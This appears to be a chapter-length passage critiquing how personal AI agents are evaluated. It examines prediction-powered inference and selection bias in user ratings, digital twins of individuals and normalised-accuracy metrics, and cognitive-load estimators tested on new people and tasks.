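Statisticians call this mistake double-dipping. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, demonstrated it with data on house prices, where reusing the training data produced intervals too narrow to contain the true value as often as they should. To avoid this, Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the labelled data into, for example, ten parts and fit ten models, each leaving out a different part. They compute the correction for each part with the model fitted without it, so every rating is used for both fitting and correcting. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) proves that the resulting 95% intervals are valid in large samples, and that the method also works when researchers fine-tune an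 existing predictor on the ratings. For a satisfaction predictor, all of a person's ratings should go into the same part.

The difference affects PULSE's findings. With human ratings alone, the interval for the change in satisfaction from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet was −4.0% to 11.8%, so the newer model might have been no better. Adding the predictions narrowed the interval to between 2.0% and 8.1%, which made the improvement statistically significant. If the interval around this new estimate were only 4% narrower than the original, it would run from about −2.6% to 12.6%, and the improvement would not be significant. The small benefit of showing users the agent's plan would also lose its significance.

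The finding that users preferred Claude 4 Sonnet to GPT-5 is better supported, because it was statistically significant in the human ratings alone. GPT-5 did better on six of seven benchmarks, but users rated Claude 4 Sonnet higher on four of the seven matching kinds of task. Some of those comparisons involved only a few dozen ratings, so the results for individual kinds of task may change with more data.

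### The people who did not answer

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the rated sessions are a random sample of all sessions. In PULSE, users chose whether to rate. Chen and colleagues checked the unrated sessions and found patterns of agent failure and user sentiment similar to those in the rated ones, which is partly reassuring. But two users whose sessions look alike in 15 features can still feel differently, and the more annoyed user may be more or less likely to rate. Song and colleagues show that when the chance of answering depends on the answer, every method they tested gives biased estimates, including a plain average of the ratings.

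The bias can be very large. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 2% of the satisfied users leave a rating but 20% of the dissatisfied ones do. The developers receive 16 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, and conclude that 29% of users are satisfied instead of 80%. They would receive the same 56 ratings if only 500 users were satisfied and the two groups responded at rates of 3.2% and 8%, so they can't tell the two situations apart from the ratings alone.

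Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose quality was estimated at 34% from user feedback and 83% after a statistical correction. The 83% is still an estimate, so it doesn't establish the system's true quality. They tested their method on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores in place of users' real opinions and simulating whether users responded. The plain average of the feedback missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A model with rough prior information about how often each kind of feedback arrives missed by 4 to 13 points, but without that information every version missed by 22 to 33 points.

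Morandi and Viswanathan argue that operators can get this prior information from the feedback channel. But the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up depends on both how many users are dissatisfied and how much more readily they give feedback than satisfied users do. An operator who uses the ratio to judge how much more readily dissatisfied users give feedback has already assumed something about how many of them there are.

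Behaviour is also an incomplete measure of satisfaction. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives copying as an example. People who ask a factual question often copy an answer they like into a document, but people who are just chatting rarely copy anything, however pleased they are. A predictor that treats copying as a sign of satisfaction will therefore underrate good casual conversations.

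The more dependable approach is to choose a small number of sessions at random and use reminders or payment to get answers about as many of them as possible. If 5% of all users respond and 80% of those respondents are satisfied, the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere between 4% and 99%. If 80% of a random sample responds and 80% of those respondents are satisfied, the share in that sample must be between 64% and 84%. A few hundred of these answers can be more useful than thousands of voluntary clicks, and testers can also use them to learn how the people who click differ from everyone else.

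### What behaviour adds to content

Most language-model judges receive only the user's request and the system's answer. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding what the user did next helps judges predict satisfaction with AI overviews, the generated summaries above web search results. They collected 554 queries from 31 people in a laboratory and 6,589 queries from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine. In both datasets, the person who searched rated the overview from 1 to 5. The commercial ratings came from a pop-up questionnaire, so that dataset excludes people who ignored it.

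The behavioural signals were how long the overview and the other results were on screen, which results the person clicked, and what they searched for next. These signals are ambiguous. Someone who spends a minute reading a web page after seeing the overview may be looking for what the overview left out, or the overview may have made them curious about something related. In Wang and colleagues' method, STaRS, a language model uses the query and the overview to label each signal as positive, negative or neutral, and then predicts a rating.

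On the commercial data, STaRS reached a correlation of 0.46 with users' ratings after training on four fifths of the queries. The best method that used only content reached 0.37. A random forest that combined a quality score for the overview with user behaviour reached 0.41, so a simpler model could get much of the benefit. Wang and colleagues put all of a user's queries in either the training set or the test set, so the 0.46 measures performance on users not seen in training. In the smaller laboratory study, they split the data by query. STaRS needed no training there, so any leak could only have helped the trained models it was compared with.

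The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers gave the same untrained language model different inputs. Removing behaviour lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35 on the commercial data and from 0.41 to 0.29 in the laboratory. Removing the text of the overview also lowered the correlation, and the drop in the laboratory was much larger, to 0.17. Behaviour therefore improves predictions when added to content but is a poor substitute for it.

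Even so, the trained model's average error on the commercial data was 1.08 points on the five-point scale, and its F1 score was only 0.26. The researchers calculated F1 separately for each of the five ratings and averaged the results. F1 combines precision, the share of predictions of a given rating that are correct, with recall, the share of actual cases of that rating that the model correctly predicts. Predicting 4 for someone who gave a 5 therefore counts as just as wrong as predicting 1. As a result, a model can rank users moderately well by satisfaction and still rarely predict their exact ratings.

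### Thirty-two dialogues and 21 predictors

Using many features with a small sample carries a different risk, overfitting, in which the model learns patterns that don't hold outside the sample. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) applied the PARADISE method from 1997 to programmers working with GitHub Copilot. The programmers used it to judge whether the code of a medical records system met requirements from HIPAA, the US law that protects health information. One requirement, for example, is that the system have procedures for creating passwords.

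The researchers began with 21 possible predictors of satisfaction and data from 32 dialogues. They removed the least significant predictor, refitted the model, and repeated this until only significant predictors remained. In the final model, which had three predictors, satisfaction was lower when the assistant's answers were longer and when it spent more turns giving information, and higher when it took the initiative. Task success was the last predictor they removed, and they conclude that whether the assistant was right did not predict satisfaction.

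Thirty-two dialogues are too few to support that conclusion. The model with all 21 predictors accounted for 73% of the variation in satisfaction, but 21 columns of random numbers would account for about 68% on average, since the expected share is the number of predictors divided by one less than the number of dialogues. Even if all 21 predictors were noise, about one would pass the usual significance test by chance, and repeated elimination makes such false positives more likely.

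Task success was dropped from the model with a p-value of 0.13. This doesn't show that task success has no effect on satisfaction. With 32 dialogues, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to be significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect. Testing the three-predictor formula on new programmers would show whether any of it holds.

The same study has stronger evidence that people can be satisfied with wrong answers. Programmers agreed with 91% to 94% of the assistant's assessments. Two experts had worked out their own answers to the same questions, and compared with those the assistant scored an F1 of 0.38 on whether the code met the requirement and 0.20 on where the relevant code was. Its explanations scored 0.52 on a measure of how similar two texts are. (The 0.20 is probably too high. The average precision was 0.15 and the average recall 0.14, and F1 cannot exceed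 both if all three averages cover the same cases.)

Agreement can be high while F1 is low because agreement compares the assistant's answer with the programmer's opinion of it, while F1 compares the answer with the experts'. If an assistant is right in 40 cases out of 100 and a programmer accepts 92 of its answers, the programmer has accepted at least 52 wrong ones. Some of the gap also comes from strict scoring, because a citation of nearby code can count as a miss even if it would have helped the programmer. In the password example, though, the assistant was wrong because it cited the code for resetting passwords instead of the code for creating them, and the participant strongly agreed with it.

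A predictor trained on those ratings would learn to recognise answers that programmers find convincing. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn against optimising an agent for their formula, because that would make its wrong answers more persuasive but no less frequent. An assistant that gave shorter answers and took more initiative might well please the programmer while still citing the wrong file.

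## Testing whether a model knows one particular person

The predictors for coding sessions and search results rely on patterns that hold across thousands of users. An agent that acts for Marta also has to account for how she differs from other people. The most direct attempt at this is a digital twin, a language model given one real person's data and asked to answer as that person would.

Simulating a particular person takes little engineering. A developer collects material about the person, such as a long interview transcript, survey answers, emails or posts. This goes into the model's prompt, followed by a new question and an instruction to answer it as the person would. Developers usually use the same model for everybody and change only the text before the question. Some also fine-tune the model on people's answers.

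Testers can check whether Marta's emails improve her twin's predictions by asking the same model the same question three times: with all her data, with only her demographics (such as age and income), and with nothing about her. If the three versions are equally accurate over many questions, her emails have not improved the predictions. Patient preference predictors, which estimate what treatment an unconscious patient would want, need the same comparison.

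The questions also have to be new. The twin is built from Marta's data, so testers can't hold out all of it and instead hold out some questions. They should remove reworded versions of those questions from the prompt too, because otherwise the twin can copy the answers.

### Nineteen new studies of the same people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) made this comparison on a large scale. The team, mostly at Columbia University, started with a panel of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, which took almost two and a half hours on average. The researchers invited them back for 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to sharing news, and put the same questions to their digital twins. The studies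 had 1,784 participants and 164 preregistered outcomes.

They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 0.833. The third column of this table converts the accuracies into points on that 1-to-7 scale.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Average miss on a seven-point scale | Correlation with people's answers |
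|---|---|---|---|
| All personal data | 0.748 | 1.51 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 1.52 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 1.60 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 2.23 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between full data and demographics could easily be due to chance. Compared with no personal data, the 500 answers brought predictions less than a tenth of a point closer to the truth. An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 above the 0.629 that random answers reach.

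Personal data improved the correlation more, though 0.197 is still weak. Peng and colleagues point out that twins can get better at ranking people without getting closer to their actual answers.

Other settings and other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, raised the correlation to 0.232 at best. The researchers also trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same personal data plus up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that much of the limit lies in the data, and that 500 answers to standard questionnaires contain only modest information about how someone will react to an unfamiliar question. The twins did match what the conventional model achieved with about 180 people's answers, with the advantage that nobody had to run the survey first.

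### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also found five systematic patterns in the twins' errors. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 0.252 of the scale away from the person's, but only 0.175 away from that of the model with no personal data.

The second is stereotyping. The twins' answers were closest, at a distance of 0.132, to those of models given only the person's demographics. If its data include the fact that Marta is a well-paid 45-year-old professional, her twin may answer roughly as a typical person of that description would, no matter how many of her emails it has.

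The third, representation bias, is that the twins are less accurate for some groups than for others. They did worse for people with less education and lower incomes, and better for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. This matters for an agent that spends money because a wrong $400 purchase does the most harm to people with low incomes.

The fourth is ideological bias. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people and in technology than people's own answers did. For example, the twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. An agent with this bias might share Marta's data when she would refuse to.

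The last is hyper-rationality. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes, so Marta's twin might assume she has read the fare conditions. In a new experiment, the twins also did not show the default effect, people's tendency to keep the preselected option. They showed it strongly in a famous older experiment, probably because the model's training data described the result. A twin that reproduces well-known findings may be recalling the literature, so it makes sense to test twins on unpublished material.

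### When the situation changes

An agent often has to predict how someone will respond to circumstances they have never discussed. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested this separately from predicting what people already think. A chatbot interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning. Models used the interviews to predict each person's current beliefs, such as whether more reliable technology would make them more favourable to cameras. The models then predicted how each person would react to a new situation, such as footage being kept for only two days and checked only after problems. Scoring for new situations was lenient, since a prediction counted as correct if it came within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale.

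The best model predicted current beliefs correctly 77.56% of the time, and a different model did best on new situations, at 68.61%. Always giving the most common answer scored 65.77% and 58.18%, so personal data added 10 to 12 points. When participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 84.84% of the time on current beliefs and 85.66% on new situations. The best models were therefore 7 points behind the participants on current beliefs and 17 points behind on new situations. The participants' figures come from only 13 people, and the models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

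Li and colleagues then swapped the interviews to see what kind of information the models were using. With a person's own interview on the same topic, GPT-4o correctly predicted 74.66% of current beliefs. With the same person's interview on a different topic, accuracy fell to 58.56%, almost the same as with demographics alone (58.49%). For new situations, the three figures were 63.11%, 44.64% and 39.83%. The model was using what people had said about the topic, and very little of that carried over to other topics. Similarly, an agent may learn almost nothing from ten years of Marta's travel emails about how she wants it to deal with her landlord.

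The most common mistake in new situations was misjudging whether a person's opinion would change. On healthcare, GPT-4o got this right only 49% of the time, though it did much better at predicting the direction of change. With longer interviews, average accuracy on new situations stayed within one point of what the model achieved with just five questions and answers. An agent with this weakness will tend to act on Marta's old opinion after the circumstances behind it have changed.

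### What 85% means in the simulations of 1,000 people

The best-known result in favour of digital twins looks much better than these. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to answer questions as that person would from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. The twins reproduced people's answers "85% as accurately as participants replicate their own answers two weeks later".

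That figure is a ratio, which the paper calls normalised accuracy:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the twin gets right}}{\text{share of the answers that the person repeats two weeks later}}$$

The raw accuracy was 68.85%, and participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers. The twins therefore got almost one answer in three wrong.

In a later revision of the paper, the team removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to the interview questions, replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, and built additional twins from people's answers to other survey questions. This table gives the new results for 132 questions, both raw and divided by participants' self-agreement of 78.8%.

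| Source of the prediction | Answers right | Divided by self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 57.2% | 73% |
| Twin with demographics only | 58.6% | 74% |
| Twin with interview | 68.2% | 87% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 71.8% | 91% |
| The same person two weeks later | 78.8% | 100% |

Personal data helps here. The best twins beat predictions from demographics alone by 13 points and closed about two thirds of the gap between those predictions and people's own consistency. Park and colleagues also checked their twins for the Columbia distortions. Twins built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person more often than with a model that had no personal data (73% against 64%), the opposite of the Columbia result. The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted levels of education shrank from 6.9 points with demographics alone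 to 2.7.

The newer model doesn't explain why the two studies disagree, because personal data had already added about 12 points with GPT-4o. The difference in their questions is a more likely reason. In the Columbia study, people faced new experiments and unfamiliar material. The General Social Survey asks about subjects that come up when people talk about their lives, and Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. Twins built from survey answers were also given the person's answers to the rest of the same survey. Both results make sense if twins are good at filling gaps in subjects their data covers but poor at predicting reactions to something new, which HugAgent also found. Three of the paper's authors co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people,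 and a fourth holds shares in it.

For an agent with a payment card, the more relevant results come from five economic games in which participants decided how to share or invest real money. Two-hour interviews about participants' lives helped the model a lot in predicting their opinions, but personal data did not measurably improve its predictions in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, and 0.28 when guessing the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

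### Why the ratio can mislead

Normalised accuracy measures how close a model comes to the best that one could expect, given that people are inconsistent. That is reasonable for scientific purposes, but it is the wrong number for deciding whether an agent may act. Someone who reads the original 85% as a success rate would expect 15 mistakes in 100, when the raw figure implies 31. If the assistant buys a ticket Marta doesn't want, she loses the money whether or not she might have answered differently two weeks later.

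The ratio also makes weak predictors look strong. Predicting the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, scores 73% in the table. Even random answers would score about 44%.

Normalised accuracy can also hide differences in risk. Park and colleagues grouped the survey questions by how stable people's views on them are over two years. The best twins had a normalised accuracy of 0.92 on the least stable group and 0.91 on the most stable, but their raw accuracy was 68.8% and 74.7%. An agent that acted equally freely on both groups because their normalised scores are similar would make about six more mistakes in every hundred on the least stable questions, where people's minds are less settled and asking them is more worthwhile.

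A model can score 100% or more without knowing the person perfectly. Suppose a traveller accepts a certain kind of offer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of her answers will agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. A model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 80/68, or 118%. Averaging also distorts the score, because Park and colleagues calculate the ratio for each person before taking the mean. On a personality test, their best twins had a normalised correlation of 1.00, although the average raw correlation was 0.86 and participants' correlation with themselves was 0.95.

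An agent that acts on probabilities needs them to be informative as well as calibrated, and the revised paper reports both. When the researchers asked the twins for probabilities, the forecasts were well calibrated with or without personal data, but their Brier skill scores differed. This score measures how much a set of forecasts reduces squared error compared with always forecasting the overall frequencies, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect forecasts. Twins given demographics scored 0.03, twins given interviews 0.21, and twins given both interviews and survey answers 0.28. The demographic twins' probabilities were therefore calibrated but gave almost no information about the individual, much like the guess that every traveller has an 80% chance of accepting the airline's offer.

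### Forecasting what someone will endorse

Interviews and surveys are expensive, and most agents will work from records that people have left behind. *Agentic Taste Modeling*, by Alexandre, describes a test that uses such records, the archives of five prolific Twitter users. The researchers collected books, films, organisations and other things that these users or their frequent contacts had endorsed in July 2024. An AI agent could search a user's posts up to June 2024 and had to estimate the probability that the user would endorse each item. About 20% of the items came from the user, and the rest came from the contacts and counted as neutral.

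Always answering "neutral" would have been 80% accurate, since 80% of the items were neutral. With the first set of instructions, every model did worse. The models were overconfident and treated faint signs of interest as strong evidence. A coding agent then studied the logs and rewrote the instructions twice, adding guidance on how much probability to assign for each kind of evidence. After this, Claude Opus 4.7 reached an accuracy of 85% and a Brier skill score of 0.25. Given a random endorsed item and a random neutral one, it would assign the endorsed item a higher probability 84% of the time.

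This 85% is the share of correct answers, unlike the ratio in the simulations of 1,000 people, but it is only five points above a guess that ignores the user. The ranking is more useful. According to Alexandre, the model could filter a pool with 20% good items into one with about 70%. That would be good enough for a newsletter, but if an agent bought everything that passed the filter, about three in ten purchases would be wrong.

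The result may also be somewhat optimistic. The coding agent improved the instructions by looking at failed predictions, and Alexandre mentions no separate set of users or items for checking the final version. Opus 4.7 is also much newer than the posts, so some of them could have been in its training data. Under the final instructions, the model estimated who had written each post, which is not quite the same as estimating what the user likes. If a friend recommends a novel that the user would love but never mentions, the correct answer in this test is "neutral". Still, the basic design is sound and easy to copy. A developer can cut a person's records off at a certain date, predict what they do in the following month, and compare the predictions with a constant guess.

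### Matching the average customer

Some impressive results apply only to groups. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) from Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had said how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. The researchers had language models play consumers with the same demographics and write a short reply about each product. They then converted each reply into a rating from 1 to 5 by measuring its similarity to reference sentences, such as a statement that a purchase was very likely.

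According to the abstract, this method achieves 90% of human test-retest reliability, but no participant answered twice. The researchers repeatedly split each survey's participants into two halves and correlated the products' average ratings in one half with those in the other. The 90% is the correlation between simulated and real averages divided by the correlation between halves. It means that the simulated consumers ranked products about as well as a second panel would have. Like normalised accuracy, this ratio can exceed 100%. If the two halves correlated at 0.60, a predictor that produced the true averages would correlate with either half at √0.60, or 0.77, and score 129%.

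Simulated ratings can match the real average even when they rank products poorly. In one variation of the study, the researchers removed the demographics from Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions. The simulated ratings then had the same mean (4.0) and the same spread across products (0.1) as the real ones, and the distribution of ratings within each survey was closer to the human one than before. But the score for ranking products fell from 92% to 50%. The model's ratings had become generally positive, as people's are in such surveys, and depended less on the product.

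Maier and colleagues compared the simulations with what people said they would buy, not with what they actually bought. They also note that simulated consumers can't fully capture things like a tight budget. The method may help a company make an early selection from 57 toothpastes it could develop, but an agent deciding whether to order one for Marta needs evidence about her and about actual orders, which this study doesn't provide.

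### The minimum report for a personal model

Before anyone relies on a model of one person, testers should report four results: how much it improves on a baseline, how well it ranks options for the same person, how accurate it is in new situations, and how accurate it is for different groups. The table gives an example for an assistant like Marta's, with invented percentages of correct predictions.

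| Source of the prediction | Familiar offers | Pairs of offers in the right order | New kinds of offer | Travellers who pay for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer or order | 80 | 64 | 70 | 62 |
| Demographics only | 81 | 65 | 70 | 63 |
| All personal data | 86 | 71 | 72 | 66 |
| Same person two weeks later | 91 | 88 | 87 | 90 |

The gain over the baseline is the third row minus the better of the first two, which is 5 points for familiar offers. The report should give raw figures rather than ratios, with the last row beside them to show how consistent people are. It should also give the number of people and a confidence interval for each figure, particularly in the last row, since few people may have answered twice.

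To test how well a model ranks offers for one person, testers take two offers made to the same traveller, one of which she preferred, and count how often the model puts them in the right order. This test matters most for an agent choosing between options for Marta. It needs its own baseline, because nearly everyone prefers certain offers, and a model can rank those correctly without knowing anything about her. In the personality test that Park and colleagues used, twins given only demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with each person's pattern of traits. The Columbia study calculated its correlations across people, which measures whether a model can tell Marta from her colleague. Testers should state whether they measured ranking for one person or differences between people.

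New kinds of offer should differ from anything in the person's data, such as a hotel change when the data covers only flights. In the invented table, the gain for these offers falls to 2 points, so the assistant has little reason to treat its personal model as better than a guess about travellers in general.

The last column covers the group that would suffer most from a mistake. If people who pay for themselves are a small part of the test, overall accuracy can be 86% even when accuracy for them is 66%, which means the assistant would misjudge about one in three of them. Testers should choose groups in advance, by who would suffer most from errors as well as by education, income and age, and recruit enough people from each to measure differences in accuracy.

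## Testing estimates of cognitive load

On Tuesday at 2:10 pm, Marta's calendar showed that she was giving a presentation. The assistant usually has no such clear evidence and has to estimate her cognitive load from other signs. It can then hold a question until she has a free moment, shorten what it shows her, or take over part of a task, such as entering passport details while she compares fares. If the estimate is too low, the assistant interrupts her at a bad time, and if it is too high, she never sees the airline's offer.

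### What counts as load

The most common criterion is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, which people fill in after a task. It has six scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high number always means more load. NASA's manual then has the person go through all 15 pairs of scales and pick, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight. Suppose Marta has ten minutes to rebook a cancelled flight:

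| Scale | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 85 | 5 | 425 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 55 | 2 | 110 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |

The products add up to 1,025, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of 68. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average of the ratings, which here is 52. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 29 comparisons of the two versions and found the unweighted version sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive. Researchers can use either version, as long as they don't mix the two within a study.

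Neither version shows whether a score of 68 means too much workload. Hart, who helped develop the scale, thought the field was a long way from a "redline" that would hold across tasks. Researchers often divide the scores they have into groups instead. *Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction* (Wong, Singh and colleagues, 2026) splits each dataset's ratings into thirds, so "high" means high for that experiment, and the people who gave those ratings may have been comfortable.

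A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. The person presses a button whenever a tone sounds, and slower presses suggest that the main task leaves less attention to spare. This is close to what an agent needs to know before it interrupts, but reacting to the tone is itself extra work. Measuring errors and response times on the main task adds no work for the person. However, *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can keep their errors low by trying harder, so the error rate stays flat while the load rises.

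### Signals from the body, the mouse and the text

An agent can't give Marta a questionnaire every minute, so it needs signals that don't require her input. One well-studied signal is EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Pušica, Mijović and colleagues (2025) reviewed 83 studies of it in *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*. As tasks get harder, theta waves usually grow stronger at the front of the head and alpha waves weaker towards the back. Wong and colleagues found that models using only the frontal electrodes tended to rank above models using all of them, which is encouraging for headband designs.

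Other bodily signals are easier to collect and at least as ambiguous. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in dim light. Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, tends to fall under cognitive load, but also during exercise.

Typing and interaction logs need no extra equipment. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in the cursor's vertical direction and the time it spent hovering were among the best indicators of load while people answered general-knowledge questions. However, a long hover may also mean that the person has left the computer.

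Language models can estimate cognitive load from text alone. In *Precision Proactivity* (2025), a study of AI-assisted work, a language model's load scores correlated at 0.30 and 0.43 with two other text-based measures. Software computed all three measures, so the correlations provide little evidence that the scores match the load workers felt.

Kuo and colleagues compared a language model's ratings of cognitive load with people's. Each of 162 participants did one of three computer tasks: writing an email from an attachment, buying items in a mock web shop, or solving a mystery with a chatbot. They did a basic, a more complex and a badly presented version of the task, and filled in the NASA-TLX after each. Gemini 3.1 Pro then did the same tasks in the role of a human participant and rated them. The table shows the average totals, out of 600.

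| Task | Ratings from | Basic | More complex | Badly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 288 | 318 | 308 |
| Email | Model | 57 | 92 | 112 |
| Web shop | People | 122 | 158 | 201 |
| Web shop | Model | 119 | 185 | 150 |
| Chatbot | People | 277 | 345 | 314 |
| Chatbot | Model | 102 | 138 | 133 |

The highest correlation between the model's ratings and people's, 0.834, came from the chatbot task. It was calculated from 54 pairs of averages that mix all six scales, so a model would achieve some of that correlation just by rating talking to a chatbot as more mentally than physically demanding.

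In every task, the model correctly rated both altered versions as harder than the basic one. It put the two altered versions in the wrong order for the web shop and the email task, although the difference between people's ratings for the email task could be due to chance. The model did worse at comparing tasks. People found the basic email task more than twice as demanding as the basic web shop, but the model rated it about half as demanding. An assistant using these ratings to choose a light job for a tired Marta would have given her the email task. Kuo and colleagues reduced the errors by fitting a separate straight line for each task from the model's ratings to people's. But they tested each line on the same averages they used to fit it, and a new task would have no human ratings to fit a line to.

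### Designing the experiment

To test an estimator, testers need moments when they know the load was high, and they usually create them by setting the difficulty of a task. In the n-back task, people hear a series of items and say whether each one matches the item *n* steps earlier, which gets much harder as *n* grows. In NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, people track a moving target, watch instruments, keep tanks at the right level and answer radio calls, all at the same time.

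Pušica and colleagues warn that if the hard level adds a subtask, such as the radio calls, a model can score well by detecting that someone is listening to a radio. It is safer to use the same subtasks at every level and make them more frequent at harder levels. Results from such experiments are modest. For people not seen in training, one of the best models distinguished two levels of the task battery 76% of the time, and a model for four levels of simulated air traffic control reached 55%.

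The difficulty levels also have to be close enough together to resemble the distinctions the agent will face. In a widely used dataset, 48 people rated their load once during a multitasking test and once at rest. A model separated low from high ratings with 90% accuracy, but nearly all the low ratings came from the rest period, so it had mainly learned to distinguish working from resting. Marta's assistant needs to distinguish a routine email from a delicate one. Levels so hard that people give up are also unsuitable, because load may then fall as difficulty rises.

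The next control is for arousal and physical effort, since Marta's heart also races when she runs for a gate. Pušica and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did the task battery at two levels while exercising. The model was right 70.8% of the time for people on a treadmill and 56.7% for people on a static bike, which is not much better than chance. A thorough test would have people do easy and hard tasks both sitting and walking, and also do an easy task for a cash prize. If the estimate rises with the walking or the prize but hardly changes with the difficulty, it is tracking arousal. Developers can start with existing recordings, since one of the public datasets that Wong and colleagues used varies both workload and physical activity.

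### New people, new sessions, new tasks

Splitting the data by person matters even more here than it does for satisfaction ratings, because a few minutes of recording produce hundreds of nearly identical samples. Khan, Asadi and colleagues (2026) ran tests with and without this split on the same data in *A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification*. Their 38 participants drove in a simulator, at night and in rain, while doing the n-back task at three levels. A headset measured blood flow at the front of the brain, and the researchers cut the recordings into windows of 10 to 30 seconds.

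The model reached 100% accuracy when overlapping windows were divided at random, because the same seconds of recording could appear in both training and test data. Without overlap, it still reached 97%. On people who were not in the training data, the best accuracy was 56%.

| Data | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Blood flow, 38 drivers, three levels | 97–100%, random windows | 56%, new people |
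| EEG, 48 people, three levels | 99%, same people | 66.8%, new people |
| EEG, three memory tasks | 86–89%, same task | Below chance, new task |

The second and third rows come from the review by Pušica and colleagues. For the second row, each person gave one rating for work and one for rest. EEG differs enough between people that the model could match a recording to a person and output the rating that person had given.

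Accuracy alone is hard to compare between studies, because guessing is right half the time with two equally common levels and only a quarter of the time with four. Pušica and colleagues therefore use κ, the coefficient that PARADISE used for task success:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_0 - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_0$ is the accuracy and $p_e$ is the accuracy of guessing. If the three levels in the driving study were equally common, κ falls from 0.96 with random windows to 0.34 with new people.

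Tuning on the leaky test, which used random windows, would also have led a developer to reject the version that worked best for new people. Small training steps and overlapping data gave the best result on random windows, while the largest steps and no overlap gave the best result for new people. The 56% may be slightly too high, because it is the best of many configurations.

Pušica and colleagues found that 37% of the studies they reviewed used random splits. Some of the others report excellent results for new people, such as 98% on four levels of a memory task with 13 participants. Such results come mostly from tightly controlled tasks in which people do one thing and barely move. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of EEG methods, reports that choices such as which participants to exclude can change results substantially even on the same dataset, and that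 the field has no standard benchmark.

A model's average accuracy on new people can hide large differences between them. *Synheart Capacity* (2026), a model that estimates stress and effort from wearable sensors, made predictions for each of 21 people after training on the other 20. Its mean balanced accuracy for effort was 0.72, but individual scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.99. Balanced accuracy is the average share of correct answers within each class, and guessing between two classes scores 0.5. An assistant would do better to ignore the sensor for someone at the bottom of that range.

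*Single-Channel EEG-Based Cognitive Load Assessment in Online Learning* (2026) calls its within-person results optimistic and recommends a stricter test. Each person is left out of training in turn and used to test the model, which is compared with a baseline that always guesses the most common load level. The analysis is then repeated with shuffled labels. If the model doesn't perform clearly better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, there is no good evidence that it has learned anything about load.

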